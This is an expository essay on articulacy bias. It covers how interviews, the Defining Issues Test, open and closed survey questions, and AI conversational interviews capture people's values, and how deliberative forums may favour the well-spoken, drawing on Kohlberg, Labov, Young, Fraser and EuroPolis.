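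The interviewee from the kibbutz was articulate. The loss occurred in *r*, the reader's part of the process, and the remedy was a better manual. The village results are harder to interpret. Villagers differed from the urban samples in schooling, in familiarity with being questioned by strangers about hypothetical thefts, and quite possibly in what they believed, and a stage score combines the effects of all three.

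Interviewers may also find what they are looking for. Rest and colleagues observe that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice Kohlberg used to define his highest stage. The interviewees of Carol Gilligan, a feminist critic of Kohlberg, sounded like feminists, and a third team's interviewees denied that they deliberated about their moral actions at all. Rest and colleagues had a rival method to defend, and the three teams were studying different people. Still, their observation is a fair reason not to assume that an interview clearly shows how someone thinks.

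### Replacing the explanation with a list

James Rest developed a rival method, the Defining Issues Test, in the 1970s. Participants read dilemmas such as Heinz's, then rate and rank a set of considerations by importance. One is whether a community's laws are going to be upheld. The considerations are fragments, mostly questions, which Rest kept short so that readers would have to complete the argument themselves. He theorised that people who already think about what justifies a law will see the point of an item about it and rank it high, while others will find it odd or unconvincing. The test also includes a few items that sound grand but mean nothing, to detect people who choose whatever sounds most impressive.

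Kohlberg thought Rest's test "quick and dirty", but postconventional thinking appears more often on it than in the interview. This could mean that the interview misses thoughts people cannot put into words, or that people taking the test favour principles they only half understand, and the higher scores alone do not show which.

The list did not remove the advantage of schooling either. In large samples running from junior high school pupils to people with doctorates, Rest and colleagues report that education accounts for 30–50% of the variance in scores. They see this as evidence for the test, because they expect education to develop moral thinking. The same figure will trouble anyone worried about articulacy bias, although it is larger than it would be in a sample with a narrower range of schooling, such as the adults of one town. The test also requires the reading level of a 12-year-old,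 and researchers discard questionnaires that look unreliable. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *DIT2*, revised the test partly to discard fewer people. Any weak readers among those discarded are missing from the results, as are people who leave a box empty.

In two studies reported in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability*, Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) gave the test to adolescents in the top 0.5% for intellectual ability. These adolescents scored higher than average pupils of their own age and higher than college freshmen four to five years older. Of the psychological characteristics the researchers examined, superior verbal ability best explained the lead. They could not confirm that the test measures something distinct from verbal ability, and advised anyone who studies moral reasoning to measure verbal ability too.

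In reply, Rest and colleagues cited a 1999 review of more than 20 studies by members of their own group. It found that scores still predicted the things they should, such as professional decisions and gains from moral education, after taking verbal ability or general intelligence into account. That is good evidence that the test measures something else as well, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fairness. Suppose that a person's score is

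score = *a* × *m* + *b* × *w* + noise

where *m* is the quality of the person's moral thinking, *w* is verbal ability, and *a* and *b* are the weights that the test gives to each. The reply shows that *a* is above zero. It leaves open how large *b* is. If two groups think equally well about morality but differ by one unit in verbal ability, their average scores will differ by *b*. A test can therefore be useful for predicting what individuals do and still be unfair when researchers compare a well-schooled group with a poorly schooled one.

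Sanders and colleagues recommend adjusting for verbal ability, which deals with this if verbal ability affects only how well people take the test. If years of reading and arguing also improve moral thinking, the adjustment removes part of a real difference in moral thinking. The same difficulty arose in Denise's twenty minutes with a researcher.

Replacing the interview with a list of answers probably reduced the problem but certainly didn't eliminate it, because choosing among written answers still takes verbal skill. It takes much more when the answers are compressed fragments of moral philosophy than when they are plain statements such as "Residents should be able to appeal to a human official."

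### Which answers predict what people do

Another way to compare the formats is to see which answers fit later conduct. The sociologist Stephen Vaisey did this in *Motivation and justification* (2009), using the National Study of Youth and Religion. The study surveyed about 3,300 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 by telephone in 2002 and 2003, and most of them again in 2005. Researchers also interviewed a few hundred of them at length in person.

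In the interviews, the teenagers could not articulate clear principles for deciding what was right. Many said that they just knew, or went by feeling. In the telephone survey, they chose one of four answers to what they would do if they were unsure what was right in a particular situation: do what would make them happy; do what would help them get ahead; follow the advice of a parent, teacher or other respected adult; or do what they thought God or scripture told them was right. Their choice strongly predicted behaviour they reported more than two years later, such as drug use and cheating at school.

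Vaisey compared the open interview to describing a suspect to a sketch artist, and the survey to picking the suspect out of a line-up. Michael Polanyi's witness from the previous section, who knew the face but could not describe it, would do better at the line-up. On this account, the teenagers had moral commitments that guided them, and the interviews mostly recorded their difficulty in talking about those commitments.

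This is good evidence that teenagers can explain a value poorly and still act on it, because the same study recorded their poor explanations, survey choices and later behaviour. But a pattern across the whole group doesn't prove anything about any single teenager.

 

Teenagers who chose God or scripture also tended to have religious parents, friends and congregations, who may have kept them out of trouble whatever the teenagers themselves believed. Statistical controls can only partly separate these influences from belief. The teenagers reported their own behaviour, so those who wanted to appear good could have picked the respectable answer in one survey and left out their cheating in the next. The study also did not compare the two formats on equal terms. That would have required having coders sort each interview into the same four categories, then testing whether the sorted interviews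 predicted behaviour less well than the survey choices did.

Articulacy bias is a difference between people, and most of the teenagers explained themselves poorly, so even if the list clearly predicted behaviour better than the interviews did, that would not be enough to show bias. Researchers would also need to show that the list helped the least articulate most, for instance by finding that these teenagers' choices predicted their behaviour as well as fluent teenagers' choices did, while their interviews predicted it worse.

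Defenders of interviews think critics are looking for the wrong thing in them. Pugh (2013), in *What good are interviews for thinking about culture*, describes four kinds of information in an in-depth interview. People present themselves as honourable, which reveals what they think deserves admiration. Their metaphors and jokes reveal how they picture the world. They also show their feelings and how they feel about having them. Pugh wants researchers to expect and analyse contradictions between these, instead of treating them as a fault in the method.

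This reply is strong when the interviewer is skilled. Denise offers a cliché about treating people well, but she may go quiet when she describes the morning she hurried someone, and a good interviewer would notice. However, the record then depends on the interviewer's interpretation, and a middle-class academic may read some people's silences better than others'. There is also a practical reason to want people to talk. Knowing that a teenager would ask a respected adult helps predict what the teenager will do, but a council writing a housing policy needs to know what people object to and what they would accept instead.

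### Empty boxes and short answers

Most people who state their values to an institution do so by answering an open question in a survey, without meeting an interviewer. In Pew Research Center's data, people with less formal education skipped more of these questions, whereas John Geer found that almost everybody answered them.

Differences in how the answers were collected help reconcile the two findings. Geer worked with election surveys in which an interviewer asked the questions aloud and wrote down the replies. Pew's panel members type their answers alone into a box on a screen. People find it awkward to say nothing to an interviewer, and they can easily give a rough answer aloud. Geer's result therefore shows that most people can respond when a person asks them, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so on a web form.

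In a later experiment, published in 1991, Geer found that the issues people raise in answer to open questions tend to be the ones that matter to them. This supports taking the content of a short answer seriously, but it doesn't show that whatever the person left out was unimportant.

Follow-up questions test more directly whether a short answer reflects a thin view. In Royzman and colleagues' interviews, a single follow-up question brought out the rule behind "It's immoral." Soubhik Barari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,800 people in a web survey to chatbots that could ask them to elaborate. Probing produced more detailed and informative answers, but people liked the survey slightly less. So some answers in ordinary surveys are short because people stop early. It is unclear how much of the added detail people already had in mind and how much they made up because the chatbot kept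 asking.

The evidence on language is weaker. Hispanic adults skipped more of Pew's open questions, but the panel offers its surveys in Spanish as well as English, and the groups differ in age and schooling. A better test would randomly assign bilingual people to answer in their stronger or weaker language and compare both sets of answers with their choices from a list.

### Speaking to an AI interviewer

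If typing is part of the obstacle, letting people talk might remove that part. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, tried this in Germany in autumn 2025, randomly assigning 1,039 online panel members to a spoken interview about migration, a typed one, or a choice between the two. A language model asked the questions and followed up on the answers. Afterwards everyone filled in a standard questionnaire on the same subject.

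| | Spoken | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per person | 609 | 300 |
| Median words per person | 556 | 222 |
| Average length in minutes | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| No difficulty giving answers | 56% | 79% |

People who spoke produced about twice as many words as people who typed, and took less time. The medians are further apart than the averages because a few people typed far more than the rest. In the typed interviews, answers got shorter after about the tenth exchange, which Wuttke and colleagues take as a sign of fatigue.

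These figures cover only the 571 people in the final sample, a little over half of those assigned. The researchers excluded about a quarter of participants because they could not match their interviews to their questionnaires, a step that relied on participants copying a number correctly. Others did not finish, disproportionately those who had been told to speak. Most participants who could choose between speaking and typing chose to type.

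This selection could explain some of the extra words. Suppose that half of the people assigned to speak would say 800 words and the other half 400, and that half of the quieter group give up. The average among those left rises from 600 to 667. Selection would have to be far more severe to turn 300 words into 600. The larger problem is that the people who gave up may have been those who dislike hearing themselves talk, have a stammer, or lack a quiet room. If so, asking people to speak produced longer transcripts but lost these people altogether. In the terms of the first section, speech may have raised *e* and lowered *s*.

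The article's main results do not separate people by education, so they can't show whether speaking narrows the gap between the well-schooled and everyone else. Readability scores varied far more among typed interviews than among spoken ones. This might mean that differences in schooling show more in writing than in speech, but the variation could also come mostly from punctuation, because the scores depend on sentence length and people typing in a chat often leave out full stops, whereas software punctuates a transcript. The typed and spoken versions also used different models and interfaces, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of speaking instead of typing.

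Longer answers do not necessarily express more views. *Voice-Based AI Feedback in Higher Education* (Tamme, Schilling and Hantel, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which spoken answers to follow-up questions had about three times as many words as written ones but only 0.3 more themes. Another experiment it cites, with 634 participants, found that people gave more differentiated answers by text message than by voice and disclosed more that was socially undesirable, so people with unpopular opinions may prefer to type them.

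Transcribing spoken answers also introduces errors. *Mic Drop or Data Flop* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), written partly by a vendor of AI interviewers, reports that good systems get about 5% of English words wrong, or about 11% when they transcribe in real time, and that heavy accents may make this worse. At 11%, a 600-word interview would contain about 66 wrong words. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" would reverse an opinion. Researchers can correct errors later from a recording, but Wuttke and colleagues kept no audio, presumably to protect privacy, so nobody can check what a participant with a strong accent said.

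Tirumala and colleagues point out that systems that turn speech into text before interpreting it also lose the tone of voice. This removes much of what Pugh values in an interview. For example, a transcript would include Denise's cliché but not the catch in her voice.

### What a list adds

Participants in the German study mostly felt that the conversation captured their views much better than the questionnaire did, and the transcripts partly support this. Supporters of the Social Democrats and of the liberal Free Democrats gave fairly similar answers on an 11-point scale about restricting immigration, averaging 5.2 and 6.6. But social cohesion made up 19% of what the Social Democrats' supporters talked about, compared with 9% for the Free Democrats' supporters. Wuttke and colleagues offer these contrasts as illustrations, not as estimates for German voters, but they do show that people who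 give similar answers on a scale can be worried about different things. Even so, many participants said they would rather have the questionnaire next time, especially those who had typed their side of the conversation.

Offering a list of answers can also change what people say. In experiments, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what was the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. About 62% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but about 5% gave an answer in that category when there was no list.

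Defenders of lists can fairly point out that people may care about independent thinking but not mention it, or may call it "having common sense" and have their answer put in another category. The gap would then measure how much the open question missed. But the list may equally have supplied an attractive phrase to people who would otherwise have answered something else, which would produce the same numbers.

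In 1987, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott found a clearer case of a list distorting answers. They asked respondents to name the most important problem facing the country and deliberately listed four that people rarely raise, including the quality of public schools, while inviting them to name a different one. About 60% picked one of the four, compared with only 2.4% who mentioned any of them when asked without a list. Offering an "other" option does little to reduce the influence of the listed choices.

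Lists can also lead people to give opinions they don't hold. In surveys around Cincinnati, George Bishop and colleagues asked about the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. But that question also screens out some real opinions, because people who doubt their right to a political opinion will take the chance to decline, including some who hold one.

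Nicholas Emler and colleagues argued in 1983 that scores on the Defining Issues Test reflect political outlook more than moral development. They found that conservative students could raise their scores by answering as a radical would. The students evidently recognised the postconventional answers, but had ranked them lower because they disagreed with those answers or with the sort of person they associated with them. As a result, they had received lower scores for moral development.

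The usual compromise is to ask an open question first and build the list of answers from the replies. Wuttke and colleagues suggest using AI interviews for that first stage. This keeps researchers from relying only on their own ideas. But Joe's concern will make the list only if someone in the first round says clearly enough that decisions need a human appeal, and the person sorting the replies understands it. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell from the final percentages that the concern is missing.

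## The argument that public reasoning favours the articulate

Since the 1990s, critics have argued that public discussions also favour people like Anna, and that the advantage is harder to see in a meeting than on a form. A discussion should still solve the problem with lists, because Joe no longer depends on somebody having thought of his answer in advance. Suppose the county invites Anna, Joe and a dozen other residents to spend a Saturday deciding how the housing software should work. Joe can bring up his sister's letter, Anna can ask what was wrong with it, and they may discover that they want the same right of appeal.

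### What deliberative democrats ask of citizens

Deliberative democrats hold that political decisions are legitimate when they rest on reasons citizens have given one another, not just on a count of votes. Tali Mendelberg's *The Deliberative Citizen* (2002) finds no definition of deliberation that every theorist accepts, but many theorists want people to rely on reasons that address the needs or principles of everyone affected. Bächtiger and Beste (2017) add that the classic version of the theory expects people to listen, show respect, weigh what they hear and sincerely try to understand each other. On this view, Joe should explain his opposition to the software with a reason the others could accept, and they should listen to him.

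The philosopher Jürgen Habermas hoped that the only force in such a discussion would be that of the better argument. This should appeal to Joe, who has no money and no friends on the council, because a good argument ought to count for as much from him as from a landlord.

### The argument in five steps

Theorists often call the critics "difference democrats". Scudder (2015), in *Don't cut off difference to spite deliberation*, sorts their complaints by whether they concern the reliance on argument, the aim of consensus or the unequal conditions in which people meet. The part that concerns articulacy draws on several writers, none of whom sets it out in quite this form:

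1. Giving reasons in public is a skill or style that people learn.
2. Schooling and social status distribute it unequally.
3. Listeners give unequal credit to equally good contributions.
4. People who have the skill and get the credit have more influence on the outcome.
5. So a forum that admits everyone can still reproduce the inequality outside it, while appearing fair.

Either unequal skill among speakers or unequal credit from listeners would be enough to make influence unequal, so a defender of deliberation has to answer both. Suppose a panel takes up a point only if the speaker puts it in a usable form and the listeners then give it a fair hearing. A speaker at a disadvantage in either step would have fewer points taken up, even if the other step were equal for everyone.

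| | Chance of a usable form | Chance of a fair hearing | Chance the panel takes it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Joe | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Joe after training | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Joe with fairer listeners | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

Training Joe to speak as clearly as Anna still leaves him with half her chance, and making listeners fairer without training him doesn't help much more. The third row assumes that listeners discount Joe because of who he is. If they discount only the way he talks, learning to talk like Anna would also get him a fair hearing and give him the same chance as her, but he would have to give up his own way of speaking.

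### Where people learn to give reasons

In "Against Deliberation", the political scientist Lynn Sanders (1997) starts from the observation that deliberation requires a particular kind of talk. In passages that Peter Levine quotes in a blog post, she describes this talk as rational, contained and directed at a shared problem, and says that some citizens are better at it than others. People who already talk this way also look like better democrats, so those who get angry or speak up for their own interests seem to be failing as citizens.

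Iris Marion Young described the style more fully in "Communication and the Other" (1996). She argued that the norms of deliberation favour speech that is assertive, general, orderly and unemotional over speech that is tentative, is based on a particular case or shows that the speaker is upset. She traced these norms to institutions such as parliaments, courts and universities, and thought they suited educated white men better than women or members of racial minorities.

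Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, traces the history of this style. Habermas had described how private citizens in early modern Europe began to meet and discuss public affairs as if they were equals. Fraser draws on later historians who doubted that they succeeded in doing so. Republicans in revolutionary France promoted an austere way of speaking that they called "rational" and "manly", in deliberate contrast to the salons, which had been friendlier to women. In France, England and Germany, a network of clubs and societies trained middle-class men for public life. Fraser argues that the "protocols of style and decorum" of these circles marked a person's status and kept women and working people at the margins without any formal rule against them.

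The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu treated command of the prestigious way of speaking as a kind of wealth, which he called linguistic capital. He argued in *Language and Symbolic Power* (1991) that schools teach nearly everyone to recognise this way of speaking, but far fewer to use it. People who can recognise it but not use it can hear that others sound right and that they don't, which gives them a reason to keep quiet.

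Bourdieu made a related argument about opinion polls in "Public Opinion Does Not Exist" (1973). He wrote that pollsters assume anybody can produce an opinion, all opinions carry equal weight, and people agree on which questions are worth asking. In the French polls he studied, women and people with less schooling were more likely to give no answer, and the gap grew as the questions became more political. For example, a parent might readily say how strict teachers should be but have nothing to say about education policy.

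James Bohman's *Public Deliberation* (1996) distinguishes unequal power, which affects who gets into the discussion, from unequal ability to communicate, which affects what people can do once they are in. Bohman calls it "political poverty" when groups lack the developed capacity to take part at all. These groups cannot get their concerns discussed, but the decisions still apply to them, and more powerful participants treat their silence as consent. If Joe stayed silent on Saturday, the county could report that nobody had objected.

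If giving reasons is a learned skill, it can be taught, so a defender of deliberation may reasonably call for better civic education. Fraser's essay contains a version of this idea that doesn't require Joe to take lessons from Anna. She points out that women, workers, Black people and gay people have repeatedly built their own arenas of discussion, which she calls "subaltern counterpublics", where they could work out what they needed without supervision by more powerful groups. Feminists took terms such as "sexism" and "date rape" from these arenas into general debate. The county could try something similar on a small scale by letting people on the housing list meet by themselves before the Saturday session. But Fraser admits that some counterpublics are undemocratic and that even well-meaning ones exclude people, and a tenants' meeting will have its own confident talkers.

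Bourdieu's account gives a reason to doubt that teaching would be enough. Linguistic capital loses some of its value when more people have it, just as a degree impresses employers less once every applicant has one. If everyone on the panel learned to talk about rights of appeal, listeners might start to notice who had read the case law. But this applies only to the advantage of sounding better than other people. Joe would still benefit from speaking clearly enough for strangers to follow, even if everyone else learned to do the same.

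### Missing words or a discounted style

People who agree that public reasoning favours the articulate can disagree about what, if anything, the less articulate lack. Joe may not yet be able to explain his reasons to strangers, in which case he needs practice or help. Or he may explain them perfectly well in a style that Anna and the county's staff have learned to hear as confused, in which case they need to change. A dispute about schoolchildren in the 1960s and 1970s is still the best test of these two explanations.

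The British sociologist Basil Bernstein distinguished two ways of organising speech. A restricted code leaves much unsaid because speaker and listener share a situation. An elaborated code spells out the meaning for someone who was not there. To illustrate the difference, his colleague Peter Hawkins composed two versions of a story based on how five-year-olds had described a set of pictures. In one, three boys are playing football and one of them kicks the ball through a window. In the other, "he kicks it and it goes through there". Anyone looking at the pictures can follow both, but only the first makes sense without them. Bernstein thought middle-class families gave children more practice in the elaborated code, which schools then demanded.

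Joe's comment on the county's form closely fits the description of a restricted code. "My sister just got a letter, who do you even talk to" was ambiguous at the county office, but it would have been quite clear at his kitchen table, where everyone knew which letter he meant and what was in it.

In the United States, some psychologists went much further and claimed that poor Black children suffered from "verbal deprivation". Carl Bereiter ran a preschool programme that treated four-year-olds as if they had no language, and corrected them for answering "In the tree" when a teacher asked where the squirrel was. The linguist William Labov attacked this theory in *The logic of nonstandard English* (1969) and again, for general readers, in *Academic Ignorance and Black Intelligence* (1972). He pointed out that everybody answers questions with fragments like "In the tree", and that a child who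 does so has understood the grammar of the question. He blamed Bernstein for encouraging the theory, which was somewhat unfair because Bernstein opposed treating working-class children as deficient.

When Labov's team interviewed boys in Harlem, eight-year-old Leon answered almost every question about fighting with "Nope", although the interviewer, Clarence Robins, was a Black man who had grown up there. For the next interview, Robins brought crisps and Leon's best friend, sat on the floor so that he no longer towered over the boys, and introduced rude words and forbidden topics. Leon now talked so eagerly that he and his friend kept interrupting each other. Labov concluded that the social situation is the strongest influence on how people talk.

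The interviews refute the idea that Leon lacked language, and they show that a short answer in a formal setting can be a poor measure of a person's ability. They don't show which of Robins's changes mattered, because he made them all at once. They also don't show that Leon could have defended an opinion to strangers, since trading insults with a friend is a different task. Labov himself accepted that the children needed help in being more explicit, which was close to what Bernstein had said they lacked practice in.

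Labov also compares how listeners judge two speakers. Larry, a fifteen-year-old gang member, argues in a few vivid sentences full of swearing that nobody goes to heaven, since nobody really knows there is a God. Charles M., a college-educated man, uses about a hundred words to make a point that Labov summarises as "But I believe in witchcraft." Labov thinks Larry reasons better, and that people take Charles for the better thinker because they have learned to associate words like "science" and "culture" with intelligence.

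But Labov chose both speakers, and he reads Larry much more generously than Charles. To turn Larry's remarks into an orderly proof, he supplies a premise that Larry never states, that if there is a heaven, God made it. He also notes that Larry bends the rules of logic by moving from "nobody knows" to "there isn't". He gives Charles no such help, though an equally generous reader could find a real idea among Charles's hedges, namely that what some cultures call witchcraft may be a state of mind that an intoxicant can bring on. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which man reasons better, but it clearly shows, partly by accident, how much the apparent quality of an argument depends on the reader's effort.

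The two speakers also fit badly with Young's account of the favoured style. Larry is assertive, while Charles is tentative and keeps qualifying what he says. Yet Labov reports that middle-class listeners rate people who talk like Charles highly. Listeners apparently reward a mix of confidence and caution that is hard to state as a rule, and people who grew up around it learn it more easily.

A study by Bernstein's colleague Janet Holland suggests a possibility between the two readings. She asked children to sort pictures of food. Middle-class children tended to use general categories, such as things that come from the sea, while working-class children tended to group foods by their own lives, such as what they ate at home. When she asked them to sort the pictures again, many of the middle-class children switched to everyday groupings, and most of the working-class children stayed with theirs.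 These middle-class children knew both ways of sorting and had assumed that the adult wanted the general one. Some of the working-class children may also have known both but not realised that the general one was wanted. If Joe is in that position, the county only has to tell him what sort of answer it can use, rather than teach him to argue or find him a more sympathetic audience. It could say, "If something went wrong, say what you would change so that it doesn't happen to the next person."

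In Joe's case, this last explanation seems the most likely and is the easiest to test, because the organisers can ask him one plain follow-up question. If he replies that people should be able to get a decision overturned, he had the reason all along. If he is still stuck after several attempts, he may need help to work it out.

### Unequal credit for equal contributions

Even a well-worded point can fail if nobody listens to it. Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, argue that theories of deliberation assume that people have an unlimited capacity to listen. But people stop listening when a speaker repeats a familiar point, offends them or uses certain words in certain ways, and many listen only to prepare their own reply. They also form an impression of each speaker from clothes, age and skin colour before the speaker says anything. In one of Lupia and Norton's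 examples, a white woman worries so much about how a Black woman sees her that she misses what the Black woman says.

Young's *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) uses the term "internal exclusion" for cases where people are admitted to a meeting but others ignore them, patronise them or treat their way of speaking as a reason not to take them seriously. External exclusion, by contrast, keeps people out of the meeting altogether. Fraser cites research on mixed-sex meetings in which men interrupted women more than women interrupted men, took more and longer turns, and got more responses to what they said.

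Civic education can teach people to argue better, but it does least to answer the premise that listeners give some speakers less credit than others. Lynn Sanders thought that prejudice is too subtle for good arguments to defeat, and that listeners may ignore some people however skilfully they make their case.

Listeners may respond differently to two contributions because one is better than the other, so a fair test of whether they give unequal credit has to keep the content fixed while changing the speaker or the style. Priest's experiment with consumer complaints did this for style and found only small effects, but its readers were AI systems deciding individual cases on paper. They had no reason to feel bored, threatened or impressed, as people in a meeting may. Hickerson and Gastil, in *Assessing the Difference Critique of Deliberation*, thought the theoretical debate had reached an impasse,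 and turned each side's position into two propositions they could test on jurors.

If listeners understand Joe but give his view too little weight, the wrong is closer to what Fricker calls testimonial injustice. It becomes articulacy bias once his point is missing from the county's recommendations.

Scudder's remedy is "dialogical openness", a disposition to listen with humility, receptivity and generosity. She rightly points out that procedures can give people a turn to speak but cannot guarantee that anyone takes in what they say. An organiser can't make participants humble, but could turn some habits of listening into rules. For instance, anyone who disagrees with Joe could have to restate his point until he accepts the restatement before they reply. This would catch misunderstandings, but a person can restate a view accurately and still give it no weight.

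### From credit to influence

Lupia and Norton argue that people are "likely to be swayed by the skilled" if participants don't watch for differences in skill and the rules don't correct for them. Better rules might therefore reduce this influence, and defenders of deliberation have put most of their effort into developing them.

*The Prospects & Limits of Deliberative Democracy* (Fishkin and Mansbridge, 2017) describes how organisers run a Deliberative Poll. They recruit a random sample of citizens for a weekend, provide balanced information, have moderators run small groups, and let participants question experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants give their opinions in a confidential questionnaire.

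These measures address different parts of the argument. Balanced briefings and experts reduce the effect of unequal schooling, because Joe can use an argument someone else has prepared, although written briefings help strong readers most. Moderators can stop Anna from taking all the speaking time. The confidential questionnaire lets people's views count without their having to defend them aloud or disagree with a forceful neighbour in public, but it cannot undo persuasion. If Anna argued so well against Joe's objection that he now believes it was silly, he will honestly report that belief in private.

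Fishkin and Mansbridge report that Alice Siu, using data from such events, found much less distortion than critics expect. They also cite polls in rural Uganda, where many participants could not read well, as evidence that people with little schooling can weigh difficult policies. This evidence leaves open whether the better-schooled villagers had more influence than the rest. Fishkin and Mansbridge call the role of inequality an open question and want controlled experiments comparing different designs.

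Deveaux, in *Effective Deliberative Inclusion of Women*, argues that relations of subordination in private life carry over easily into political discussion. A tenant whose landlord is also on the panel may hold back for reasons unrelated to how well either of them speaks, and a moderator who sees them only at the meeting will not know why.

Lupia and Norton doubt that rules can do much about the imbalance unless enough participants already care about it. Otherwise nobody has a motive to change the procedure or to check whether the change worked. This worry is fair for groups that make their own rules but weaker for mini-publics, where the organisers set the procedure before anyone arrives and can keep it even if the most fluent participants find it tedious.

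### A forum that looks fair

The conclusion also holds that discussion can hide unequal influence. Suppose two panels each endorse the housing software unanimously. In one, the members have come to understand each other and agree. In the other, some have given in because they were tired, afraid of looking stupid or due to collect their children. The two reports can be word for word the same. Lupia and Norton call such outcomes "observationally equivalent", and warn that coerced agreement compounds the harm to the losers, because people presume they consented.

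The wording of the task can also settle part of the outcome beforehand. Lupia and Norton imagine asking Scottish nationalists to help find common ground for the United Kingdom. A nationalist who accepts the task has conceded the main point, and one who refuses looks unreasonable. Similarly, a panel on "how to introduce the software fairly" excludes the view of a resident who doesn't want it at all. Lupia and Norton therefore suggest that groups should not always aim for agreement, and may do better to acknowledge their differences and leave them unresolved.

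The equivalence holds only if people see just the final report. The county could ask members for their private opinions before the discussion, after it, and again a month later, and have each member explain the recommendation separately. Members who had merely given in would probably explain it badly or abandon it. Less articulate members would also explain it badly, so the opinion a month later is the better test.

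Defenders also respond to the conclusion by pointing out that the alternatives to deliberation, such as voting and lobbying, are unequal too. In many countries the rich and the educated vote more, and a company that cannot make its own case can hire someone who can. Levine adds that privileged people often show their privilege by refusing to give reasons at all. Autocrats say "because I said so", and ordinary people have long demanded explanations from rulers who would rather not provide them. Joe, too, complained that his sister had received a decision and had no one to ask about it.

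This reply is right about lobbying but only half right about voting, because voting needs much less articulacy than discussion does. A barrister's vote counts the same as that of someone who cannot write a paragraph. But a ballot offers fixed choices, so Joe can vote for a right of appeal only if someone has proposed one. The argument therefore gives good reason to let people vote privately after they have talked, but much less reason to drop the talking.

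Jackson's *Going Beyond Deliberation* draws a more radical lesson. Bohman and other deliberative theorists concede that large social inequalities are inconsistent with equal deliberation. Jackson replies that they should then put reducing inequality first, treat it as a requirement of democracy rather than one side in a debate, and accept strikes and disruptive protests as democratic means to it. Fraser likewise holds that people can take part as peers only where there is rough social equality. Jackson and Fraser may well be right about the long run, but strikes and protests also need articulate organisers who can persuade others to join, and someone still has to decide how the housing queue will work this year.

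Deliberative theorists have incorporated much of the criticism. *The Long Life of Nancy Fraser's "Rethinking the Public Sphere"* counts attention to inequality among the parts of Fraser's essay now established in their field.

### Stories, greetings and rhetoric

If the trouble is that forums reward one style of speaking, they could welcome others. Young proposed adding three forms of communication to argument. Greeting covers how people acknowledge each other before getting down to business, from a handshake to an offer of food. Rhetoric includes the humour, images and emotion that speakers use to reach a particular audience. Storytelling conveys what a situation is like to someone who has never been in it. In Young's example, wheelchair users asking a university for resources would have to describe the obstacles in an ordinary day before others could see the point of the request. Lynn Sanders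 suggested testimony, in which people state their own perspective without having to show that it serves a common purpose.

This would help Joe, who already has a story. His sister got a letter turning her down, rang the number on it, waited, and reached somebody who could only read the letter back to her. That story is better evidence about the system than anything Anna has said, and Joe might never have told it under a strict rule that contributions must be general.

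The philosopher Seyla Benhabib objected that greeting, storytelling and rhetoric cannot justify a law, which has to rest on reasons that everyone can share. As Jackson recounts, John Dryzek would accept all three, and even gossip, as long as they lead people to reflect and do not coerce them. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because they concern different stages of deliberation. The panel can learn from the story that something is wrong, but not whether every refusal should carry a right of appeal or how long an appeal should take. People who never heard the story will also want a reason for the rule. Somebody has to turn the letter into a proposal, and if Joe does not do it himself, whoever does it for him can change what he meant.

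Storytelling also takes skill. Labov describes boys in Harlem competing for status through verbal games and improvised insults, which Larry would win and a shy boy would lose. A forum that welcomes stories would give Larry the hearing he deserves but do little for someone who stammers or whose troubles are dull and complicated. Telling stories also requires people to reveal more of their private lives than arguing does. Anna can cite a principle without discussing her private life, while Joe has to tell a room of strangers about his sister's housing problems, which she may not want him to do.

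Young acknowledged that speakers can manipulate an audience with stories and rhetoric. She replied that they can do the same with arguments, and that the remedy in both cases is for others to criticise what they hear. Criticism works less well for stories. The panel can ask Anna for evidence that appeals reduce errors, but doubting Joe's account of his sister's phone call feels like calling him a liar, so a skilled storyteller may meet less resistance than a skilled arguer.

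How much the extra formats reduce inequality depends on whether the same people do badly at all of them. If some residents argue poorly but tell a clear story, and others do the reverse, both groups get a second chance to put a concern on the agenda. If confidence, schooling and familiarity with meetings help with both, the new rules mostly give good speakers another way to influence the agenda. A panel can guard against this by using stories to find out what problems exist and then checking how common they are. In Joe's case, the county could look up how many other applicants had received the same letter, a number that does not depend on how well he told his story.

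## What studies of citizens' forums have found

Researchers who studied real forums have sometimes reached opposite conclusions about whether the forums favour the well-spoken, because they measured different things. If they studied the county's Saturday meeting, they could time how long Anna and Joe each spoke, grade what each said, or note whether the others took up Joe's points, interrupted him or changed the subject. They could also compare the panel's recommendations with what Anna and Joe had wanted that morning. These measures could give different answers. Joe might speak for as long as Anna and get a worse grade, or hardly speak and still get his right of appeal because Anna asked for one too.

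### Grading the talk at EuroPolis

In May 2009, 348 randomly selected people from across the European Union spent three days in Brussels discussing migration and climate change at EuroPolis, a Deliberative Poll. Interpreters translated the small-group discussions live. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, analysed 944 speeches about migration from 13 of the 25 groups.

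Coders scored each speech with an updated version of the Discourse Quality Index, which researchers first developed for parliamentary debates. Imagine two participants who both want asylum seekers to have the right to work. One says, "My neighbour's a baker. Four years he's waited for his papers, and he just sits at home." The other says, "Asylum seekers should have the right to work. As the lady from Lyon rightly said, they could support themselves, and the whole European Union would gain from their taxes." Under the published rules, a coder might score them like this:

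| Item | Scale | The baker's neighbour | The second speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0 (none) to 3 (several well-developed arguments) | 0 or 1 | 2 |
| Common good | 0 (no mention) to 3 (the whole world) | 0 | 2 |
| Respect for others' arguments | 0 (belittles them) to 3 (values them) | 1 | 3 |
| Respect for migrants | 0 (denigrates them) to 3 (explicit respect) | 2 | 2 |
| Asks a question | no or yes | no | no |
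| Tells a personal story | no or yes | yes | no |

The baker's neighbour gets at most 1 for justification because the rules treat a story as an illustration, which supports a conclusion only weakly.

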